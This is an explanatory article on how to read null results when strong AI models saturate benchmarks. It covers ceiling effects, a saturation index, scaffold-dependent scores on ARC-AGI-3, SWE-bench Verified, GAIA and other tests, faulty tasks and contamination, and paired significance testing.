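# Reporting null results when strong models saturate a benchmark

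## What is being compared, and when a benchmark counts as saturated

A null result is a comparison that finds no reliable difference between two conditions. In AI research, the conditions are usually two models, or one model with and without extra software around it. Researchers give both the same tasks and count how many each passes. Strong models now pass nearly every task in many standard benchmarks. When both conditions pass nearly every task, the measured difference between them will be close to zero, whatever the true difference is.

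Statisticians and psychologists call this problem the ceiling effect, in which many measurements pile up at the highest value an instrument can record. If half of a class scores 100 on an arithmetic test, the test still separates pupils who have learned the material from pupils who haven't, but the teacher cannot use it to rank the top half. A new teaching method that helped only the strongest pupils would not change the marks, and a researcher who overlooked the ceiling might wrongly conclude that the method does nothing. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and blame the instrument for a real limit in the people being measured. In reaction-time experiments, for example, results bunch up at the fastest times, and this may reflect a limit of the human nervous system rather than a fault in the timing. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether a pile-up at the end of a scale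 comes from the instrument or from the people.

What can we conclude when two AI systems both score near the top of a test and it shows no clear difference between them? What further evidence would justify the stronger claim that the two are equally good, or that adding a safety check to one of them changes nothing?

### The parts of a comparison

Suppose an online shop wants software to decide refund requests. The shop collects 200 old requests, each with an experienced clerk's decision, and marks the software right when its decision matches the clerk's. The collection and the marking rule together make a benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a dataset paired with a scoring metric. A task is one item in the collection, such as a request from a customer who returns a kettle after 40 days without a receipt. The pass rate is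 the share of tasks that the software gets right, so 190 correct decisions out of 200 is a pass rate of 95%.

A model tier is a class of capability and price. The shop might choose between a developer's small, cheap model and its large, expensive one. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. In the shop, it fetches the order record, gives the model the returns policy and passes the model's decision to the payment system. A verification layer is a component that checks a model's output or proposed action and can accept, reject or return it. The shop's layer might compare each proposed refund with the price the customer paid and send back any refund that is larger.

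The shop can now compare the small model with the large one, or the same model with and without the checking layer. In either case, the largest improvement it can measure is the headroom, which is the gap between the baseline's score and the highest attainable score. If the small model already passes 190 of the 200 tasks, neither a better model nor a checking layer can add more than ten, or 5 percentage points. If the clerk got two of the other ten requests wrong, a perfect system would be marked as failing those two, and the headroom is only eight tasks.

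### A score belongs to a model and its scaffold together

A benchmark score depends on the scaffold as well as the model, though people usually quote it as a property of the model alone. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures cited in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

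ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a write-up of the predecessor model from September, had already reported a gap of this kind between the two scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it chose to save. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts).

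| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the choice of reasoning effort moves the score by as much as 45 points. With the Provider Adapter it moves the score by about 3. Someone who had only the right-hand column could report, in good faith, that reasoning effort hardly matters on ARC-AGI-3. The tasks and the model are the same in both columns. What changed is that one scaffold lifted every setting to the top of the scale, where there was no room left for the settings to differ. (Differences of a point or so in that column may also be chance. Under ARC Prize's testing policy each score comes from a single run, without averaging.)

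OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which column holds the real score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retained reasoning and compaction tripled the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, OpenAI holds that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. These positions are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests, because comparing models requires using the same scaffold for each, while comparing scaffolds requires keeping the model the same. ARC Prize now publishes both results under separate labels.

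Comparing two scores can mislead when both the model and the scaffold differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* summarizes the scaffold's effect as "Same weights, different scaffolding, different score." GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official scaffold, 92 points below GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with a different one. When both models use the official scaffold, the scores are 7.8% and 62.7%, a gap of 55 points. That is still enormous, but more than a third of the 92-point gap came from the change in scaffold.

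### Saturation as a loss of discrimination

In everyday use, a benchmark is saturated once some model gets nearly full marks, even if the benchmark still tells models apart. For example, a test on which one model scores 99% and the next best scores 60% still separates those two very well. OpenAI's launch post for the September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the word in the everyday sense for scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

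*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top-performing models apart. The top models' scores must be statistically alike and must be approaching the benchmark's ceiling, which the paper infers from the scores models have reached. The definition doesn't use human performance, because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent and models can pass the human level while remaining easy to distinguish.

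ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC-AGI test, is a set of static grid puzzles that now clearly fits the definition. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, the nonprofit's running table of scores, lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5% on it. The same ten entries range from 89.2% to 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Model tiers also score closer together on ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic's middle model, Sonnet 5.5, trails its top model, Fable 5.2, by 2 points on ARC-AGI-1 (96.5% against 98.5%) and by almost 10 on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% against 93.8%).

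To turn the definition into a number, Akhtar and colleagues built a saturation index that runs from 0 to 1. It takes the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, both written as fractions, and compares the gap between them with the gap that chance could produce. The chance part is the standard error of the difference:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff ]

Each term under the root is the textbook variance of a proportion. It describes how much a score would wander if the benchmark had drawn a different sample of tasks of the same kind. In the textbook the divisor is n, the number of tasks. Akhtar and colleagues divide by an "effective" size instead, n_eff = n^α, with α = 0.5 as the default, which makes n_eff the square root of n. Their benchmarks run from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the giants would get tiny standard errors and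 dominate the picture. The remaining steps are short:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is a ratio of signal to noise. When the top five scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows past the noise, the index falls quickly towards 0. The paper calls index values from 0.01 up to 0.3 low, from 0.3 up to 0.7 moderate, from 0.7 up to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high.

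Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, the best model passes 98% and the fifth best passes 96%. The effective size is √400 = 20. The two variance terms are 0.98 × 0.02/20 = 0.00098 and 0.96 × 0.04/20 = 0.00192. They add up to 0.0029, so the standard error is √0.0029 = 0.054. The gap of 0.02 is therefore 0.37 standard errors, and the index is exp(−0.138) = 0.87, which counts as high saturation. The table below repeats the calculation for 400 invented tasks, with one thing changed at a time.

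| Best and fifth score | α | Effective size | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 96% | 0.5 | 20 | 0.37 | 0.87 | high |
| 98%, 96% | 1 | 400 | 1.66 | 0.06 | low |
| 98%, 96% | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.99 | very high |
| 42%, 40% | 0.5 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.98 | very high |

The upper three rows have the same scores but get three different labels, so the label depends heavily on α. When Akhtar and colleagues moved α from 0.5 to 1 on their real data, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. Most of the others moved only to a neighbouring label. The index therefore seems trustworthy for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but much less so for deciding whether a given benchmark has passed a saturation threshold.

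The test in the bottom row, where the best model fails 58% of the tasks, gets a higher index than one where it fails 2%, because the variance of a proportion is largest near one half. The formula doesn't measure distance from the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. The index therefore tests only whether the top models are alike. Readers have to check the scores to see whether the models are also near the ceiling, which is the other half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores.

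### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They added widely cited benchmarks from the literature, dropped those without clear scoring or a usable leaderboard, limited the set to text-only tests, and then filled gaps, for instance in multilingual testing. The final set had 60 benchmarks. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each one, such as its age, size, answer format and whether its test questions are public.

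Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Because the labels change with α, "nearly half" is better read as a rough estimate than as an exact count. On some of the 29, the leading models may have similar scores that are well below the maximum.

Age and test-set size had the most consistent association with the index when the authors fitted all the properties jointly. The trend with age alone is modest and not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the past 24 months, 42.9% are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. Citation counts add little once age is in the model, which the authors read as a sign that years of optimisation against a fixed target matter more than how well known a benchmark is. Their data are consistent with that reading but can't establish it.

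The association between size and the index is partly arithmetic, because the number of tasks is used to calculate the index. With the invented scores of 98% and 96%, the index is 0.87 for a benchmark of 400 tasks and 0.25 for one of 40,000. The association is still useful, since a larger test can detect a smaller gap between scores, but it doesn't show that large benchmarks take longer to saturate as models improve.

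Several supposed safeguards against saturation had no visible effect. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with closed formats such as multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks looked more robust than English-only ones, but Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to their being 16 months newer on average. Private test sets, which developers keep hidden so that nobody can train on the questions, gave no measurable protection, and Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private and a sizeable benefit could easily have gone undetected. This null result therefore needs the same scrutiny as null results on saturated benchmarks. The study does support their weaker claim that secrecy alone is not a long-term defence.

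Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation somewhat better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The paper gave ARC-AGI as one example of an expert-written benchmark that had stayed unsaturated for years. The ten-way tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI shows how quickly such a claim can become outdated.

### Stagnation, contamination and faulty tasks

Top models can also have similar scores on a benchmark that isn't saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation when the models are statistically indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling. The cause may be a weakness shared by current models, noise, or a defect in the test. Stagnation can end. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026), a slide presentation of the study, gives the first ARC-AGI as an example of a benchmark where models clustered below the ceiling until a design breakthrough separated them again. That benchmark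 is now saturated. A stagnant benchmark still has headroom, so if adding a verification layer produces a null result there, lack of headroom is not the explanation.

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test questions or their answers. It raises scores without raising the ability that the test is meant to measure. Faulty tasks reject correct answers, which puts the real ceiling below 100%. Both problems turned up in SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The model solves the task if its change passes hidden tests taken from the human programmers' fix.

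By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of the remaining failures, which covered 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. For example, a task from the code-checking tool pylint could only be passed by a solution containing a function named get_annotation, a name the description didn't give. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality beyond what was described. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three. The remaining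 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages describe tasks that a strong model tended to fail, so they don't apply to the whole benchmark, but they do allow a rough estimate of its ceiling. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% is 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no honest solution could pass any of those 82, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%. A model at 80.9% would then have less than 3 points of headroom, rather than the 19 that the scale suggests. Two models tied at 80% would be close to saturating the benchmark, but a reader would probably see stagnation and expect better models to pull ahead.

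The estimate is rough because OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", which leaves some room to pass them, and because GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it got the idea from recalling that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

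To see how far the contamination went, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, over up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had access to the reference solution, and for the strongest cases a separate model checked that it had not revealed too much. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did so from the task's ID number alone. This proves the models were exposed to part of the benchmark but doesn't measure how much that raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no figure for it.

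The main difficulty in comparing two models is that nobody knows how many points each gained from memory. If both had gained the same few points, the difference between their scores would be unaffected. But OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, so a weaker model with more exposure can score as high as a stronger one. On SWE-bench Verified, this would happen just below a ceiling that isn't visible in the reported scores.

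## What a null difference near the ceiling can mean

When two systems pass nearly every task, people often conclude that they are equally good. That inference has four premises:

1. Both systems passed nearly every task.
2. The systems themselves did the work that earned the passes, and the scorer marked it correctly.
3. If one system were better by an amount that matters, the test would probably have shown a gap.
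4. The tasks resemble the work that the systems will do in practice.

Saturation makes premise 3 false. Even if the scores are accurate and the tasks are realistic, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a better system has almost no failures left to turn into passes. Premises 2 and 4 can also be false, whether or not a benchmark is saturated.

Suppose 190 of the online shop's 200 old refund requests are routine and 10 are difficult. The small and the large model both get every routine request right. On difficult requests, the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. Their expected scores are 196 and 199 out of 200, or 98% and 99.5%. This 1.5-point gap is the 30-point gap on difficult requests multiplied by their 5% share of the test. If the shop uses the software only for requests that its clerks found too difficult, the gap will be 30 points.

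### Assay sensitivity

Premise 3 requires what medical researchers call assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Suppose a company tests a new antidepressant against an established one, and both groups improve equally. Both drugs may have worked, but if the patients were recovering anyway, or if many of them skipped their pills, the two drugs would look alike even if one were useless.

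Six trials of the antidepressant nomifensine had a similar problem. They compared it with imipramine, a standard drug, and with a placebo. In five of the six, patients improved by almost the same amount on all three. Without the placebo groups, those five trials would have looked like evidence that nomifensine works as well as imipramine.

Unlike a trial that finds a difference, a trial that finds none usually doesn't show that it could have detected one, so researchers need other evidence that it could. Under the FDA guideline, they can provide this evidence by showing both that earlier trials of similar design regularly separated effective from ineffective treatments and that they ran the new trial properly, on similar patients.

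A tie on a saturated benchmark is weak evidence that two models are equally capable, just as a tie between two cold remedies is weak evidence that they work equally well when nearly everyone recovers within a week. Even if models' scores on the benchmark varied widely in 2024, it may be unable to distinguish two current models that both pass 95% of it.

### Five explanations for the same tie

At least five explanations fit a null result near the ceiling, and more than one can be true at once.

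| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The systems are equally good | They stay close on harder tasks, in a test that is large enough to reveal a gap that matters and that does separate systems known to differ |
| They differ only on harder tasks | A gap opens on harder tasks |
| There are too few tasks | The range of plausible differences is wide, and a gap emerges with more tasks of the same difficulty |
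| The scaffold or the scorer does the work | Different models hand in identical outputs, or a script without a model scores just as well, or a deliberately wrong answer does |
| Gains and losses cancel | The systems fail different tasks, and disagree more often than two runs of one system do |

Adding tasks doesn't address every explanation for a null difference. If the shop collected 20,000 requests with the same mix of routine and difficult ones, it could measure the 1.5-point gap precisely. But it would learn that the gap on difficult requests is 30 points only if it scored them separately.

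The last row needs a comparison with reruns because a model's results vary from one run to the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three programming scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On one task set, the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. The tasks that only one scaffold passed in one run were not the ones that it alone passed in the next. A researcher who had run each scaffold once could easily have mistaken these disagreements for complementary strengths.

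### A 5-point gain with 4.9 points of headroom

*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) studies a set of instructions that programmers add to a prompt in the hope of getting better code. The instructions borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that we should judge a hypothesis by whether it survives serious attempts to refute it. They tell the model to treat its own code as a guess and look for the harshest tests that could break it. İşcan published the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data. One hypothesis was that the full instructions would raise a strong model's pass rate by at least 5 points over a plain prompt.

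Of the two further conditions, one kept the Popperian section headings but put nothing under them, and the other was a placebo of the same length with ordinary advice on good programming. İşcan tested all four prompts on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with several hundred automatic tests each. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny model with half a billion parameters. The Sonnet runs left out one problem with a faulty test.

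| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6, one attempt (163 problems) | Qwen 0.5B, best of eight attempts (164 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 155 passed (95.1%) | 34.8% |
| Headings only | 156 passed (95.7%) | 56.7% |
| Full instructions | 156 passed (95.7%) | 56.7% |
| Placebo | 158 passed (96.9%) | 54.3% |

None of the differences in the Sonnet column is statistically significant. With the full instructions, Sonnet passed three problems that it had failed with the plain prompt and failed two that it had passed. The net gain is one problem, or 0.6 points. (A pilot on seven problems had suggested a 14-point advantage, which is also one problem.)

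With the plain prompt, the model failed only eight of the 163 problems. Passing all eight would have raised the score by 8/163, or 4.9 points, which is below the registered threshold of 5. İşcan reports the result as a non-detection limited by the ceiling and calls the threshold nearly unreachable, but with this baseline no prompt could have reached it.

A smaller benefit is still quite possible. The 95% interval for the gain from the full instructions runs from −1.8 to +3.1 points. The upper end is more than 60% of the 4.9 points available, so the data are compatible with the instructions eliminating more than half of Sonnet's failures.

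Qwen had far more room to improve, and every structured prompt raised its score by 19.5 to 22 points. These figures count a problem as passed if any of eight attempts succeeded, so a user making a single attempt would see different results. On single attempts, Qwen passed 5.5% with the plain prompt and 37.2% with the full instructions. İşcan did not collect single-attempt results for the headings or the placebo.

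Qwen's gains establish that these problems and this scorer can register the effect of a prompt, at least on a weak model. They leave two explanations of the Sonnet tie standing. Sonnet may plan and check its work well enough without instructions, or the instructions may help it only on problems harder than these. Running the same four prompts on harder problems would help to tell these apart. (Whether results from a weak model can serve as a screen for stronger ones is a separate question.)

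The tie between the full instructions and the bare headings on Qwen is more informative, because both scores are far enough from the ceiling for a large effect of the Popperian content itself to show. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −6.1 to +6.1 points, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The two prompts also gave different results on 24 of the 164 problems (15%), 12 in each direction. The Popperian content may help with some problems and hurt with others, or the differences may be chance. Liu and Han found almost as much disagreement between reruns of unchanged systems, though with larger models and different tasks. Rerunning each prompt on Qwen would show whether the disagreement is more than chance.

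İşcan also had Sonnet grade outputs against a written rubric, on a separate set of three cases. The average was 4.6 out of 20 for the plain prompt, 9.1 for the headings and 14.4 for the full instructions. These scores separated the conditions, which the code tests had not done, but the judge also gave 10 out of 20 on substance to a text that contained only Popperian labels, with no code or procedure. Researchers can often break a tie by finding a scorer that separates the conditions, but the separation is only useful if the scores depend on whether the work is correct.

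### A tie produced by the scaffold

When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own published benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, they found a tie with a very different cause. The benchmark requires an agent to collect records from a simulated trade database that returns them page by page. Some requests fail, some records are duplicated, and the agent has to exclude summary rows mixed in with the records. On the leaderboard, Kimi and Claude, models from two unrelated companies, both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

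The scaffold did the difficult part: it retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and summary rows, and submitted the result. The model only filled in a template. The scorer also checked only the form of the submission and the agent's own report, and never compared the records with the true ones. As a result, an invented set of records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

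To separate the two faults, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on one task with duplicate records, using five random variants of it. Each model worked once with the original scaffold and once with a slim one that left all the decisions to the model. Every submission then got two scores, one from the original scorer and one from a comparison with the true records. The second score is F₁, which combines precision P (the share of submitted records that are right) with recall R (the share of right records that the agent submitted):

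F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

It is 1 when the submission is complete and free of errors, and 0 when no submitted record is right.

With the original scaffold, all seven models got 0.987 from the original scorer and an F₁ of 1.000. They had submitted identical files, down to the last byte, in every variant, so a better scorer had nothing to separate. The slim scaffold gave these results:

| Model | Original scorer | F₁ |
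|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Here the original scorer ranks the models badly. It gives Llama 0.523 for submissions with no correct records, and it gives the top four models scores from 0.768 to 0.948 although all four returned perfect results.

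Zhang and colleagues write that the models separate fully only with both changes. That overstates the result in the last column, where four of the seven models still tie at 1.000. The repair removed the artificial tie but left an ordinary ceiling effect. In a larger run with the slim scaffold, on five tasks with ten variants each, Fable 5 averaged 0.974 and the other three scored between 0.92 and 0.94.

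Removing scaffolding also changes what the test measures. With a scaffold that handled the paging and wrote the final file, Llama collected about 83% of the records. With the slimmer scaffold it scored zero, because it could not write out and submit what it had fetched. For a company that plans to use the original scaffold, the seven models are interchangeable on this task, and it should buy the cheapest or use the script.

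The larger run also contains a near-tie between GPT-5, which averaged 0.930, and the smaller Haiku 4.5, which averaged 0.924, because differences in their scores cancel out. GPT-5 reached 0.9 or more in 72% of its runs, against 60% for Haiku, but its worst run scored 0, while Haiku's worst scored 0.787. Someone who needs every run to be usable would probably prefer Haiku, despite its slightly lower average.

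Not every benchmark has this scorer problem. Zhang and colleagues fed corrupted results in the correct format to the official scorer of τ-bench, another agent benchmark, and it rejected them. Switching between the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench still moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, although with only 15 tasks per combination, much of that could be noise.

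### Do strong models make scaffolds matter less?

A tie between scaffolds near the ceiling may also mean that they work equally well. Many scaffolds exist to make a model plan, check its work and recover from errors. A strong model may do all this unprompted, in which case the scaffolds add nothing.

On SWE-bench, the choice of scaffold seems to affect scores less when the model is stronger. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The second range could be narrower because stronger models need less help from scaffolds, or because they have fewer tasks left to gain on. It is close to the benchmark's real ceiling, which may be around 84% because some tasks are faulty. It also covers fewer scaffolds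 and mixes two models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a study in which strong models build scaffolds for weaker ones, found that stronger models gained less and attributes this to their having less room to improve.

The best evidence for the rival view therefore comes from tests with plenty of headroom. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave models 24 hours to build machine-learning systems for competition tasks. On a 14-task subset, a single agent with a minimal scaffold won a medal in 55.7% of its attempts. The rate was 45.2% when the agent could delegate to sub-agents and 52.4% when three copies ran in parallel. The minimal scaffold also matched or beat four elaborate published ones with every frontier model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one elaborate scaffold did better than the minimal one, though not clearly.

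That is good evidence that more elaborate scaffolds don't help strong models much on this kind of work, but it doesn't show that scaffolds are irrelevant to them. When the three parallel copies could also send each other messages, the medal rate fell to 33.3%. The largest effect that Brilliantov and colleagues measured came from letting the model read files and run code, which the scaffold makes possible.

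In *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), scores were also well below the ceiling, across ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 office and software tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less from scaffold to scaffold (a rank correlation of −0.76). But the average score includes partial credit, and the share of tasks completed in full still depended on the scaffold, varying by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model. A scaffold may therefore have little effect on how much of a task gets done but more on whether it gets finished. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once per task, so some of this variation is noise.

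Other studies suggest the opposite. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests on research work, the weaker MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% with every scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.7's scores varied more between scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold and found that the best scaffold for a model depends on the task.

Liu and Han offer the most careful support for the rival view, because they compared every change of scaffold with a rerun. On 445 easier tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. All three scaffolds tied near the ceiling on these tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, which scored between 93% and 95%. They also tied on the 45 hardest tasks, where Opus passed 36 to 38. The second tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because they estimate that a set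 of 45 tasks misses a true gap of a dozen points about half the time. Some of the tasks that Opus failed may also be faulty.

A small difference on easier tasks may not hold on harder ones. In their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 1.8 points on the 445 easier tasks but by 14 points on the hardest 45. On those 45, OpenCode passed 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20.

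### The controlled comparison on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the rival view directly. GAIA's questions for general assistants require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from the easier Level 1 and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each, and registered the prediction that the strongest models would show the smallest gaps between scaffolds.

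There were three scaffolds. In ReAct, a single agent alternates between reasoning and acting. The planner-actor-rater scaffold divides the work into three roles, one of which reviews the answer. The planner-executor scaffold writes a complete plan and then carries it out. ReAct had different tools from the other two, including a full web browser instead of a search tool, so only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds isolates the effect of scaffold structure. The table shows, in percentage points, the gap between the best and worst of all three scaffolds and the gap between the two with identical tools.

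| Model | Level 1, all three | Level 1, same tools | Level 2, all three | Level 2, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 0.5 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 1.3 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

With all three scaffolds, the Claude models follow the prediction at Level 1, where the gap shrinks from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest. The prediction fails at Level 2, where Opus has the largest gap. Starace concludes that scaffolds don't reliably matter less as models improve, and offers two explanations, both consistent with the data. Scaffolds may matter more to a capable model when the questions are hard, or the better models may have scored too high at Level 1 for a gap to appear.

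The 28-point gap for Opus is weaker evidence than this suggests. It is between ReAct and a planning scaffold with different tools, and the tools may account for much of it. The table also leaves out attempts that were cut short by a fault at Anthropic's end, which mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Between the scaffolds with identical tools, Opus and Sonnet show almost no difference at either level, while Haiku shows a gap of about 25 points at both. For the Claude family, this comparison supports the rival view.

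Gemini is the exception. Its two planning scaffolds were 1.3 points apart at Level 1 and 10.9 points apart at Level 2 (95% interval 3.5 to 18.6). This is one of ten such comparisons, so the larger gap could be due to chance. Still, someone who had tested Gemini only on the easier questions would have reported a null result and missed what may be a substantial difference.

A ceiling in part of the test can even make a scaffold look harmful. Starace had predicted that planning ahead would help most on questions with attached documents. At Level 2, Gemini with ReAct already answered every document question correctly, so the planner-executor scaffold could not improve on them. It gained about 19 points on the other questions and lost about 3 on the document questions, so the registered comparison between the two came out 22.6 points against the prediction. Starace therefore warns against reading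 such results as evidence that planning hurts.

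## How large a difference the data could have shown

A comparison that finds no difference between two systems may have had little chance of finding one. To work out that chance, a researcher needs to know how many tasks there were, how many the baseline failed, and how many the two systems disagreed on.

On an invented benchmark of 164 programming tasks, a model passes 160 on its own. With an added check that reviews its code and returns faulty code for another attempt, it passes 162. The pass rate rises from 97.6% to 98.8%, a gain of 1.2 percentage points. Could chance alone explain that gain?

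### The tasks on which the results differ

Both conditions attempted the same tasks, so the results form a two-by-two table:

| | Passed with the check | Failed with the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed without the check | 159 | 1 | 160 |
| Failed without the check | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 162 | 2 | 164 |

Three tasks failed without the check and passed with it, and one did the reverse. Statisticians call these four tasks discordant pairs. The other 160 tasks had the same result in both conditions, so they don't show which condition is better.

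McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the discordant pairs. If the check made no difference, each discordant task would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a fair coin. Four tosses have 16 equally likely outcomes. In one of them there are no breaks, and in four there is exactly one. Doubling the total, to count splits that are just as uneven in the other direction, gives the p-value:

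p = 2 × (1 + 4)/16 = 0.625

A useless check that changed four results would therefore produce a split at least this uneven 62.5% of the time (p = 0.625). By convention, researchers call a result significant only if p is below 0.05.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a more favourable case, with eight fixes and one break among 20 tasks. The p-value is 0.039, and the 11 tasks on which both methods agree do not affect it.

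The most favourable pattern for a check is that it fixes some tasks and breaks none. Even then, a few fixes are not enough:

| Tasks fixed, none broken | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

With five or fewer discordant pairs, the exact test cannot give a significant result, whatever the true effect. The baseline in the invented example failed only four tasks. A check that fixed all four and broke nothing would have given p = 0.125. If a check breaks even one task, it has to fix eight to reach significance. (İşcan's plain prompt failed eight problems, so a rival prompt would have had to fix at least six of them.)

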